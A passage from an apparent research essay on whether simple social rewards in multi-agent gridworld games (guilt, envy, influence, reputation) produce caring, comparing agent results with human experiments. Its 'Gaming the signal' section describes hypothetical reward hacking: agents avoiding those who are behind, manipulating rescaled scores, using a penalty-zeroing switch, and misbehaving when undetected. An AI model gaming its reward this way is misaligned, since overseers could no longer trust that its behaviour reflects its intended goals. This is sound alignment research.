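| Agents' best weights | 5 | 0.05 | 100 |
| People, all games | 0.467 | 0.331 | 1.4 |
| People, dictator games | 0.266 | 0.387 | 0.7 |
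| People, strategic games | 0.727 | 0.214 | 3.4 |

The first row isn't on the same scale as the others, because smoothing the agents' rewards strengthens both weights. Smoothing multiplies both by the same factor, though, so the last column is still a fair comparison. No amount of smoothing makes both weights humanlike. A factor of 6.6 would bring the agents' guilt up to the human average, but their envy would then act like an α of 33, about 70 times the human average. The agents mostly used one term at a time, so the ratio of 100 compares two kinds of agent rather than two weights in the same agent.

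Human guilt may be too weak to produce the cleaning that guilt produced among the agents in Cleanup. The 2018 short-run model by Hughes and colleagues requires an effective β above 1, and none of the 144 human estimates is that high. Most of these estimates are group averages or medians, so some individuals could still be above 1. Cleaners who get some of the apples also need less guilt than the model requires.

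Human envy may be strong enough to motivate punishment in Harvest. With an α of 0.467, a player who trails four others gains from fining one of them if the target loses at least 12.6 units for each unit the player gives up. The beam in Harvest takes 50, so a person of average envy would have a reason to fire at someone far enough ahead. The agents' much larger α may only have made this easier to learn.

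Some people aren't envious at all, which averages also obscure. About 40% of the estimates of α are zero or negative, and a negative α means that a person values others' gains even while behind. Fehr and Charness describe an experiment in which students chose between 400 for each player and an option that kept their own 400 but gave the other player 750. They chose the second option 69% of the time. An agent with an α of 5 would value it at 400 − 5 × 350, or −1,350. Half the students even gave up 25 of their own 400 to raise the other player's payoff to 750. Later experiments found that students of economics and business care less about equality than other people do, so these results may not apply to everyone.

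Nunnari and Pozzi suspect that α, the measure of envy, is higher in strategic games because it also reflects reciprocity, the wish to repay kind or unkind treatment. The agents' envy does not include reciprocity.

### Children mind being behind before they mind being ahead

Developmental psychologists study the two aversions separately with the Inequity Game. An experimenter puts sweets on two trays, one for each child. One child can pull a green handle to accept the division or a red handle to reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Rejecting a smaller share shows an aversion to being behind, and rejecting a larger one shows an aversion to being ahead.

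Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in seven societies and found an aversion to being behind in all seven by middle childhood. Only older children in some societies reject being ahead, according to the summary of work with this game in *Reward type influences adults' rejections of inequality* (McAuliffe, Benjamin and Warneken, 2022). *Willingness to produce disadvantageous outcomes in cooperative tasks* (Lionello-DeNolf, Benvenuti and Suarez, 2022) reports that aversion to being behind appears at about age four and aversion to being ahead at about eight. It adds that aversion to being ahead has also appeared in children who had repeatedly collaborated during an experiment.

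*Common and distinct equity preferences in children and adults* reports a similar difference in fitted weights. When children's decisions affected their own payoff, their weight on being ahead was −0.19 for gains and −0.24 for losses, so if anything they liked being ahead, though only the weight for losses was clearly below zero. The adults' weights were 1.36 and 1.48, far above the averages in the meta-analysis, so the change of sign is more informative than the sizes.

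The presence of another child also affects the two aversions differently. In *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, eight- and nine-year-olds rejected being ahead only when another child was there, so this aversion seems to depend on having a partner. Children of all the ages tested rejected smaller shares more often with a partner present, but they also rejected some without one. Part of what looks like envy may therefore be disappointment at seeing a bigger pile of sweets go elsewhere.

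Even in adults, guilt depends on what is at stake. McAuliffe and colleagues had 104 pairs of adults play the children's game in a public plaza in Massachusetts, some for Skittles and some for tokens exchangeable for money. The adults rejected shares smaller than their partner's for both rewards, but they rejected larger shares only when playing for Skittles. The agents' formula uses the same β for every reward, so it would need a different β for each kind of reward to reproduce this.

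Culture may still matter among adults. Nunnari and Pozzi found that people in southern Europe (in which they include Turkey) were more averse to being ahead of others than people in northern Europe and the United States were.

Envy is a better candidate for an innate drive than guilt, because it comes earlier and appeared in all seven societies. Guilt could still be innate despite developing late. Puberty also comes late without being learned, and an innate drive could lie dormant until a child has enough experience of sharing to trigger it. But a fixed timetable doesn't easily explain why guilt appears in some societies and not in others.

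### Learning guilt from someone else

Adults' guilt can shift within a single session. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues tested this in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning of others' preferences* (2025) using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it leaves both with nothing.

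In the first of two experiments, 200 participants responded to offers that gave them between about 10% and 90% of the money. They then made the same kind of decision for another person, the Teacher, and learned after each one what the Teacher would have preferred. One Teacher usually rejected offers that gave the Teacher the smaller share, while another usually rejected any unequal offer, including those that favored the Teacher. Finally, the participants decided for themselves again.

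Compared with people who had decided for the first Teacher, those who had decided for the second now rejected favourable offers more often. The change in rejection rate differed between the groups by about 10 percentage points for offers of 70% and 15 points for offers of 90%. In the second experiment, the Teacher gave no feedback on the most unequal offers, yet the groups still differed by about 12 points on offers of 90%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people infer the Teacher's own levels of envy and guilt, and don't just memorise which offers to reject. FeldmanHall, Otto and Phelps had found earlier, in *Learning moral values* (2018), that another person's desire to punish strengthens one's own.

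The journal eLife published the 2025 work but rated its evidence "incomplete". One reviewer pointed out that the work had no group without a Teacher. In the second experiment, the difference on the most favourable offers came mainly from people who rejected them less after the first Teacher, so they may have learned to put up with being ahead. The same reviewer thought that simple generalisation between similar offers could explain the results without any inference about the Teacher.

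These objections weaken the claim that people acquired guilt more than the claim that guilt is open to social influence. Participants were assigned to a Teacher at random, so something about the Teachers must have caused the difference between the two groups, whichever group changed. The larger limitation is that the participants were adults making decisions about small sums of money minutes after the lesson, so the result shows that guilt can be adjusted but not how children develop it.

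Recent experience can also change how people react to being behind. Lionello-DeNolf and colleagues had people play a card game with a confederate, someone secretly working for the experimenters. In the first phase, the confederate let some participants win by 5 points to 2 more often than others. In the second, participants could let the confederate win by the same margin without losing anything themselves. They were more willing to do so if they had recently been ahead. This could be gratitude, but the agents' smoothed reward would produce much the same behaviour. A player who has won several rounds has the higher running total, so letting the other player win narrows the gap.

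The guilty agents in the Cleanup experiment had their β from the start of training and only had to learn how to act on it. In children, guilt itself may be partly learned. If so, the experiment shows how guilt affects a group, but not which innate signals lead a person to develop it. A closer test of the simple-drives hypothesis would start agents with a β of zero and some more basic social drive, and see whether they developed an aversion to being ahead.

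That also makes the experiments less encouraging about caring, because the gifts of apples came from guilt, which is less likely than envy to be innate. Envy produced the policing in Harvest and the spite in the button game.

### People in Cleanup

Seven years after the first inequity-averse agents, some of the same researchers published a direct comparison with people, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). At University College London, 120 participants played Cleanup in 24 groups of five and were paid according to their own scores. Each group played seven episodes in which players were identifiable and seven in which they were anonymous. Half the groups played the anonymous episodes first.

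In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each of the five had cleaned recently. In the anonymous condition, the other four players looked the same, and participants saw only their own bar.

Groups cleaned for an average of 396 steps per episode when players were identifiable and 337 when they were anonymous. Their collective return was 1,227 when identifiable and 982 when anonymous. The anonymous groups still did 85% as much cleaning and earned 80% as much, so Hughes, Zhu and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that anonymity destroys cooperation.

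Some of that remaining cleaning may have been self-interested. A player who was the only one in the group to clean much collected about 150 apples, compared with about 110 for players in groups where nobody did. But when the other four were all cleaning, a player did better by free-riding. Free-riders in that position collected about 466 apples, compared with about 372 for each player in groups where all five cleaned.

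The human groups also tended to rotate the cleaning, whereas the guilty agents of 2018 had two steady cleaners. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues scored rotation from 0, if one player takes every turn in the river, to 1, if all the others have a turn before anyone goes back. The human groups averaged 0.62 when identifiable and 0.58 when anonymous, a small difference, and both scores are well above the 0.25 that two alternating cleaners would get. Guilt might have been expected to encourage rotation among the agents too, since a player who has just eaten a lot has the most to gain from letting others catch up.

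In a statistical analysis, turn-taking accounted for about 71 of the 245 points by which identifiable groups did better. The rest must have come from other factors, such as more cleaning overall.

### A reward for reputation

To reproduce the pattern, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues trained new agents with an intrinsic reward for reputation:

intrinsic reward = −α × max(average cleaning − own cleaning, 0) − β × max(own cleaning − average cleaning, 0)

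This reward has the same shape as the inequity aversion reward, but it compares how much the agents have cleaned instead of how many apples they have eaten. The amounts compared are running totals that fade with time. Each agent had an α between 2.4 and 3.0 and a β between 0.16 and 0.20. With an α of 2.7 and a β of 0.18, an agent whose total is 6 below the average loses 16.2 on that step, and one whose total is 6 above it loses about 1.1. The first penalty represents the discomfort of looking less generous than others, and the second represents the discomfort of being taken advantage of. The motive resembles the approval reward in Byrnes's theory.

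For the anonymous condition, the researchers added a lot of noise to the agents' information about who had cleaned.

| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Collective return | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

People played longer episodes than the agents, with different growth rates, so only the changes between conditions are comparable. Every change went in the same direction for people and agents, but the agents reacted more strongly. Anonymity reduced the agents' return by 44% and people's by 20%. Human cooperation seems to depend less on reputation than the agents' cooperation did.

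The agents' reward penalises them directly for cleaning too little, which also makes their success less surprising. The inequity aversion reward has no term for cleaning, so those agents had to discover that it helped. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes everyone already knows that players ought to clean. A person in a new group has to learn what earns a good reputation there, and the model leaves out that learning.

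### Whether envy, guilt or influence could explain the human result

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues argue that neither inequity aversion nor social influence predicts the effect of anonymity. Inequity aversion depends on how rewards are distributed, regardless of who receives them, and the influence reward doesn't explicitly require an agent to know which agent it is influencing. If people cleaned only for these reasons, hiding their identities should have made no difference.

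This argument rests on the formulas, because the researchers didn't test the older agents in the anonymous condition. It also depends on the inequity-averse agents' direct access to everyone's rewards. People have to watch who is eating and remember it, which is much harder when four players look identical. An agent that had to work out by sight what the others had collected might well clean less under anonymity, and so might an influence-seeking agent that had to predict the next moves of four players it couldn't tell apart. The human results count more against the two rewards as programmed than against envy, guilt or a taste for influence as human motives.

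The reputation explanation has independent support from participants' own ratings. On a seven-point scale, they rated how much they worried about what others thought of their cleaning at about 4 when they were identifiable and below 2 when they were anonymous. But the colours and bars in the identifiable condition also helped players see whose turn it was, repay those who had cleaned and fine those who hadn't. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues don't claim that reputation is the only explanation.

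A concern for reputation could also help explain the findings in children. Lionello-DeNolf and colleagues describe an experiment in which children who had each won a prize could either give a spare one to another child, who would then have more than they did, or throw it away. Seven- and eight-year-olds shared the spare prize more often than younger children, and the psychologists who ran the experiment suggested that children care more about looking generous as they get older. If so, a child might start with a drive to be well thought of, learn that the people around them disapprove of taking more than one's share, and end up with something that looks like guilt. The innate drive could still be simple, but it would be different from the one in the 2018 agents.

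The Cleanup experiment can't show whether people learn to cooperate the way the agents did, because its participants were students who had done most of that learning in the two decades before they arrived. Their groups' scores didn't improve significantly over the seven episodes of either condition. Each student played about 28,000 steps in all, while each reputation-seeking agent trained in the game for 100 million.

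## What would count as caring, and how these agents measure up

Reputation-seeking agents reacted to anonymity in Cleanup much as students did, but behaving like people in one game doesn't show that an agent cares about the other players. The evidence needed to show caring depends partly on what we should expect a simple drive to produce, and writers on AI safety disagree about that.

### Sympathy, empowerment and complex values

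Byrnes starts from the fact that people sometimes turn out compassionate. In *Reward Function Design*, he argues that human social instincts seem to prove that a reward function can produce a learner that isn't ruthless. In *Social drives 1*, he attributes much of human social instinct to one hypothesised circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He sorts the circuit's output by whether the observer sees another person as a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about the observer.

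| | The other person is not thinking about the observer | The other person is thinking about the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward | Approval reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward | Provocation reward |

Sympathy reward is the pleasure a person feels when a friend seems happy, and the displeasure they feel when a friend seems to suffer. Approval reward is the pleasure they feel when a friend thinks well of them. A person can get a faint version of approval reward by imagining how a friend would react. Byrnes believes people do this thousands of times a day and experience the result as pride.

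Sympathy alone could do harm. Someone moved only by sympathy would be inclined to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink, or to put that person in a machine that supplies pleasant experiences, with or without consent. Byrnes thinks approval reward usually outweighs such impulses. He also estimates that humans have dozens of innate drives, and expects separate circuits for play, loneliness and love. Even if one circuit explains compassion, then, the full list of drives may not be short.

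Nobody knows how to write such a reward for a powerful machine. Byrnes calls this an open question in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) and allows that no suitable reward may exist. A reward function is a tiny part of a program but has enormous effects. If DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero were rewarded for losing, it would become superhumanly good at losing. Writing a good reward is hard because it can depend only on what the program detects. A penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying. Byrnes would therefore expect an agent with one simple social reward to learn whatever triggers that reward, and to be indifferent to others wherever its indifference goes undetected.

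Jacob Cannell, who proposed testing brain-like altruism in closed simulations, puts more weight on empowerment. In his view, hunger, thirst and pain are relieved too quickly to train a brain, and most human learning serves some mix of empowerment, curiosity and altruism. A child who has learned how other people behave tries to influence them, and social status is roughly a measure of that influence. Altruism separately adds other people's goals, as the brain has learned to model them, to a person's own.

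On Cannell's view, the influence reward should make agents good at getting reactions from others, and it did. But caring about others would also require altruism. The closest thing to altruism in these games is the group reward that Jaques and colleagues tried, but it passed the others' rewards directly to each agent, so no agent had to work out what another wanted.

The strongest doubts come from the view that human values are too complex to grow from a short formula. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky (2016) argues that an AI that had to act well without further information from humans would need preferences containing a large amount of data, and that one that directly wanted something simple would not act acceptably. He also argues that value is fragile, because leaving out one part can ruin the whole. For example, an agent with every human value except a dislike of boredom might repeat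 its best experience forever.

His colleague Nate Soares makes a similar argument about kindness in *Niceness is unnatural*. Kindness benefited human ancestors, but many mechanisms that aren't kind could have provided the same benefits. Soares thinks the form kindness took in people depended heavily on the details of their ancestral environment and on how their minds worked. If he is right, an agent with one simple social reward would probably find some other way to get those benefits during training, and there would be little reason to expect it to act kindly elsewhere.

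Soares's argument challenges the simple-drives hypothesis more directly than Yudkowsky's does, because he traces the details of kindness to the genome and the design of the brain. Yudkowsky's definition concerns an AI that gets no further data from people, while a child gets such data for many years. Adult values could therefore be very complex even if the genes supply only a few drives.

### Whether others gain or lose

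An agent that cares about another should prefer to make the other better off rather than worse off. The guilty agents that Hughes and colleagues trained prefer this while they are ahead, but the envious agents prefer to make the other worse off while they are behind.

Guilt also stops motivating help once the agents have equal rewards. Suppose the two rooms in Give apples started with the same number of apples and both agents ate at the same pace. The guilty agent could still feed the other without losing anything, but it would have no reason to press the button because it would have no penalty to reduce. In the experiment that Fehr and Charness describe, students in a similar position usually raised the other player's payoff.

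Another test is to reverse what an action does. If the button in Give apples removed the other agent's apples instead of adding to them, an agent that cared would learn to stop pressing it. A guilty agent that was ahead would also stop, while an envious agent that was behind would start. An influence-seeking agent might keep pressing as long as the other agent reacted as strongly as before, since it can earn as much reward by shutting another agent in a box as by letting it out.

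Its messages seem to have been helpful mainly because listeners could ignore the ones that weren't.

A preference that sometimes reverses could still be a form of caring. In Byrnes's theory, the human circuit also reverses, making a friend's suffering unpleasant and an enemy's pleasant. But people learn who their friends are partly from how others treat them. An envious agent's preference reverses as soon as another agent gets ahead, so it would gain from fining even a partner that had cleaned the river for most of the episode and then found a good patch of apples.

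An agent that compares rewards can also misidentify who deserves help or punishment, as happened with the low earners who stopped moving in Demir and colleagues' unequal version of Harvest.

### Help in unfamiliar situations

Someone who cares about a friend can find new ways to help when circumstances change. The guilt term led agents to help in different ways, by cleaning in Cleanup and pressing buttons in two of the smaller games. But they learned each behaviour by trial and error in the game where they used it. This is evidence that the reward is versatile, but it doesn't show whether an agent that has learned to help in one game would recognise an opportunity to help in another.

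Researchers could test this by training a guilty agent in Cleanup, turning learning off, and moving it to a game where pulling a lever clears the river. The agent would first need experience with levers from games where they had nothing to do with helping. If it had learned that clean water feeds the others, it might try the lever, but if it had learned only to fire a beam at waste, it would ignore it. No such test seems to exist for either reward.

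A simpler experiment would add a sixth agent to Cleanup that looks like the others but whose rewards don't count in the inequity penalty. An agent penalized for earning more than others might leave apples for the newcomer at first, because its policy responds to what it sees. With further training, it would probably do this less and less, because earning more than the newcomer brings no penalty.

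Byrnes illustrates the same problem with spiders. Genes can build a detector that makes the sight of a large spider unpleasant, but not one that directly detects a nearby spider that is out of view. If the unpleasantness depended only on sight, people would learn to deal with spiders by closing their eyes. Byrnes suggests that the brain avoids this by generalising before it computes the reward, so that believing a spider is near triggers the same unpleasant reaction. Sympathy could then extend to a friend in another country, or to a stranger who resembles a friend in some relevant way.

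The inequity formula can't extend to a newcomer, because it applies only to the agents that the programmers listed. The version of the influence reward that uses a model of other agents is a little more flexible, since the model could learn to predict a newcomer. But better predictions would only help the agent get reactions from the newcomer.

### Gaming the signal

A drive depends on a signal, and there may be easier ways to change that signal than helping anyone. Byrnes says people use several such ways to avoid the displeasure of seeing someone suffer. They may look away, or come to see the person as less than human, an enemy, unimportant, or actually fine. He finds it more puzzling that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend at all. His partial explanation is that people like to think of themselves as compassionate, anxiety keeps their attention on the problem, and other drives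 such as love also play a part.

It would therefore be unfair to require perfect resistance from an agent. The original inequity-averse agents could not look away, because the program computed their penalties from everyone's true rewards. Agents in more realistic versions could. For example, the agents that Demir and colleagues trained with local information relied on old estimates for others out of sight. A guilty agent could then keep its penalty low by avoiding agents that had fallen behind and any that had recently seen them.

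An agent could also game the rescaled rewards in the same study. If its smoothed reward has ranged from 0 to 10 and is now 5, its rescaled score is 0.5. If it had once collected rewards fast enough to reach 20, the same 5 would give it a score of only 0.25. It would then appear less far ahead of the others and incur less guilt for the rest of the episode. This could benefit an agent with guilt and no envy, but the agents in the study had much stronger envy than guilt, so a lower score would usually have increased their total penalty. Demir and colleagues report neither kind of gaming.

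Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, and he argues that such rewards eventually teach capable agents to misbehave when they won't get caught. The inequity aversion reward is behaviorist. The influence reward is not behaviorist when an agent computes it from its own model of the others, and Byrnes thinks human social drives also depend on signals inside the brain. But this version of the influence reward has no term for anyone's welfare, so using internal signals isn't enough to produce concern. An agent could also game it by seeking out situations where its model overestimates its influence.

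The most direct test of caring would be to offer a guilty agent a switch that sets its penalty to zero and changes nothing else. People sometimes refuse such offers. Many avoid addictive drugs that they expect to enjoy, and some people with alcoholism take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. Byrnes explains that people judge a plan by their learned values before carrying it out, and those values can conflict with the reward the plan would bring.

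An A3C agent can't consider the switch this way because it can't evaluate a plan it hasn't tried. If it hit the switch by accident while it was ahead, its reward would improve, and it would probably learn to use the switch regularly. An agent that could refuse the switch would seem more like a person who cares, but Byrnes warns that designers would find it harder to predict, since its goals would no longer follow the reward they wrote.

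### Giving at a cost to itself

The best evidence of anything like caring comes from Dictate apples, where the guilty agents gave away apples they could have eaten. Most of the cooperation in Cleanup and Harvest is not clear evidence of this kind of sacrifice.

The gifts still have two possible explanations, because giving an apple away both feeds the other agent and reduces the giver's lead. Let B be the total guilt penalty, after smoothing and discounting, for one extra apple of lead. Suppose the giver sends one apple and k apples arrive. The giver loses 1 from not eating the apple, saves B because it has one apple less, and saves up to k × B when the other agent eats. If the giver stays ahead, giving pays when

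B × (1 + k) > 1.

In Dictate apples every apple arrives, so k is 1 and B has to exceed 0.5 for a guilty agent to give. Suppose instead that all the apples disappear on the way, so k is 0. An agent that cares about feeding the other should then stop pressing the button. A guilty agent will also stop if B is below 1, but if B is above 1 it still gains from giving up the apples, even though no one eats them.

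With the illustrative smoothing used earlier, B is 1.13, so the guilty agent would keep throwing its apples away. With the faster fading that Demir and colleagues used, B is 0.42, which is too low to produce even ordinary gifts. The gifts in the original experiment therefore suggest that B was at least 0.5, but they don't show whether it was above 1. Rerunning the game with a broken delivery system would be an easy way to find out, and would distinguish a wish to feed the other agent from a wish to have less than before.

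An influence-seeking agent would probably pass the broken-delivery test for the wrong reason. If no apples arrived, the other agent wouldn't react, so pressing the button would earn no influence. If the apples did arrive, they could greatly change the other agent's next move. If that earned an influence of 0.637, as opening the box did in the earlier example, it would be worth about 1.6 apples at the best Harvest weight of 2.52. The agent might give away its last apple for that, but it would need further influence later to justify giving away a roomful.

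Researchers haven't reported testing whether an agent trained with the influence reward will give up much of its own reward to help another. The rescuer gave up almost nothing by opening the box. A better test would make it give up more and more apples to open the box and record when it stopped. Even giving up many apples wouldn't prove concern, since a large enough weight on influence could lead to the same behavior.

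### The objection that agents only maximise a reward

Some people would consider all these tests irrelevant. The agents behave as they do because researchers gave them a reward formula and an algorithm that increases the reward. With a different formula, the same agent might spend its time turning in circles. On this view, even the gifts in Dictate apples are just a way of reducing a penalty.

But if the simple-drives hypothesis is right, rewards from innate drives also shaped people's motives, and different drives would have produced different ones. If this ruled out caring, no one would care about anyone. So the objection can't settle whether an artificial agent cares unless we can also identify a difference between how agents and people learn from their rewards.

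The objection also rests on a confusion between being shaped by a reward and wanting it. Byrnes uses "reward" for a signal in the brain, and "desire" for a learned concept that was active just before the signal and has come to seem good in itself. A person can desire world peace without ever having thought about reward signals. Similarly, training strengthens whatever led an agent to actions that were followed by reward. In Cleanup, this could be little more than a connection between seeing waste and firing the cleaning beam.

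A better reason to doubt that the agents care is that they may have no idea how other agents are doing. A person's concern for a friend involves some idea of how the friend is doing, but the published results can be explained without supposing that the agents have one. Researchers could look for such an idea inside an agent's network. If part of the network tracked whether another agent was short of apples, they could alter that signal and see whether the agent's helpful behaviour changed. An agent that helped more when the signal indicated greater need would have at least one ingredient of concern.

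The comparison with people also depends on the disputed claim that the brain runs on reinforcement learning. When a reader asked why anyone believes this, in the comments on *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes replied that neuroscientists disagree and that much depends on the definition. The brain doesn't use the algorithms that AI researchers currently call reinforcement learning, but animals do tend to repeat what has gone well, which is the older psychological sense of the term. If rewards turned out to have little to do with how people acquire their motives, both the comparison and the simple-drives hypothesis would fail.

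### Why the evidence is weak in both directions

An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose someone gives the simple-drives hypothesis a 50% chance of being true. Researchers might have a 90% chance of finding a simple social reward that increases cooperation in Cleanup or Harvest if the hypothesis is true, and an 80% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so a successful experiment should raise this person's confidence from 50% to about 53%. The 90% and 80% figures are guesses, but the two probabilities have to be close together.

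They are close because almost any reward that makes selfish behaviour less advantageous should increase cooperation. A designer could give agents a point for every piece of waste they remove, or take away two points for picking the last apple in a patch. Either rule would probably increase cooperation whether human caring comes from five innate drives or five hundred. Researchers have also increased cooperation by sharing rewards, penalising agents that clean too little, and using Wei and colleagues' mix of altruism and fairness, but these rewards can't all be the source of human caring.

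Yudkowsky and Soares could also have predicted the rise in cooperation, since they doubt that a simple reward would produce kindness outside its training conditions. Two successful independent experiments would raise the person's confidence to about 56%, but the experiments on inequity aversion and influence were far from independent. They used the same two games and learning algorithm, and some researchers worked on both.

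A failure to cooperate would also be weak evidence, because agents that care can still fail to cooperate. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* analyses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player adds a fraction of the other's payoff to its own. Suppose that fraction is 0.4, and each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who expects the other to cooperate does better to cooperate, which is worth 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.6, than to defect, which is worth 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 5. But if each expects the other to defect, both do better to defect, because defecting is then worth 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.8 and cooperating is worth 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.

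Each player should therefore cooperate only if it thinks the other is more than about 57% likely to cooperate. Two such players could settle on either cooperating or defecting, although they care about each other equally in both cases. Someone who saw them defect might wrongly conclude that they were selfish. A player that doubts its own estimate may also defect to be safe, even when the estimate favours cooperation.

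Failure by the gridworld agents on the tests of caring would also prove little. In Byrnes's account, a desire is a learned concept that a reward has made attractive, so an agent can't desire another's wellbeing unless it has some concept of it. The networks that Jaques and colleagues used had one layer of six image filters, two layers of 32 units and a memory of 128 cells, for a total of roughly 120,000 parameters, or about twice as many with the model of other agents. The networks learned from small pictures in which other agents were coloured squares.

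A network of this size might learn that an agent near the river tends to stay there, but it is unlikely to develop a rich idea of what that agent wants or how its life is going. Even a human infant with the right innate drives wouldn't become compassionate if it could learn only about coloured squares. Agents this small would probably fail whether or not the hypothesis is true.

The table compares these weak observations with a more demanding experiment on a much larger agent. This agent would learn about other minds from a rich environment, have one simple social drive, and face all the tests above. As before, the probabilities are only illustrative, and the starting confidence is 50%.

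| Observation | Probability if the hypothesis is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tuned social reward increases cooperation | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 53% |
| Small agents fail a test of caring | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Just under 50% |
| A large agent with one simple drive passes every test | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 | 91% |
| The large agent fails at least one test | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 42% |

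Success with the large agent would be strong evidence for the hypothesis, because such a result would be very surprising if the hypothesis were false. Failure would be weaker evidence against it, since the researchers might have chosen the wrong drive or trained the agent in the wrong environment. Today's language models would be poor subjects for this experiment, even though they have far richer concepts of other people than the gridworld agents. They have learned from human writing how caring people behave, so they could pass the tests whether or not a simple drive is enough to produce caring.
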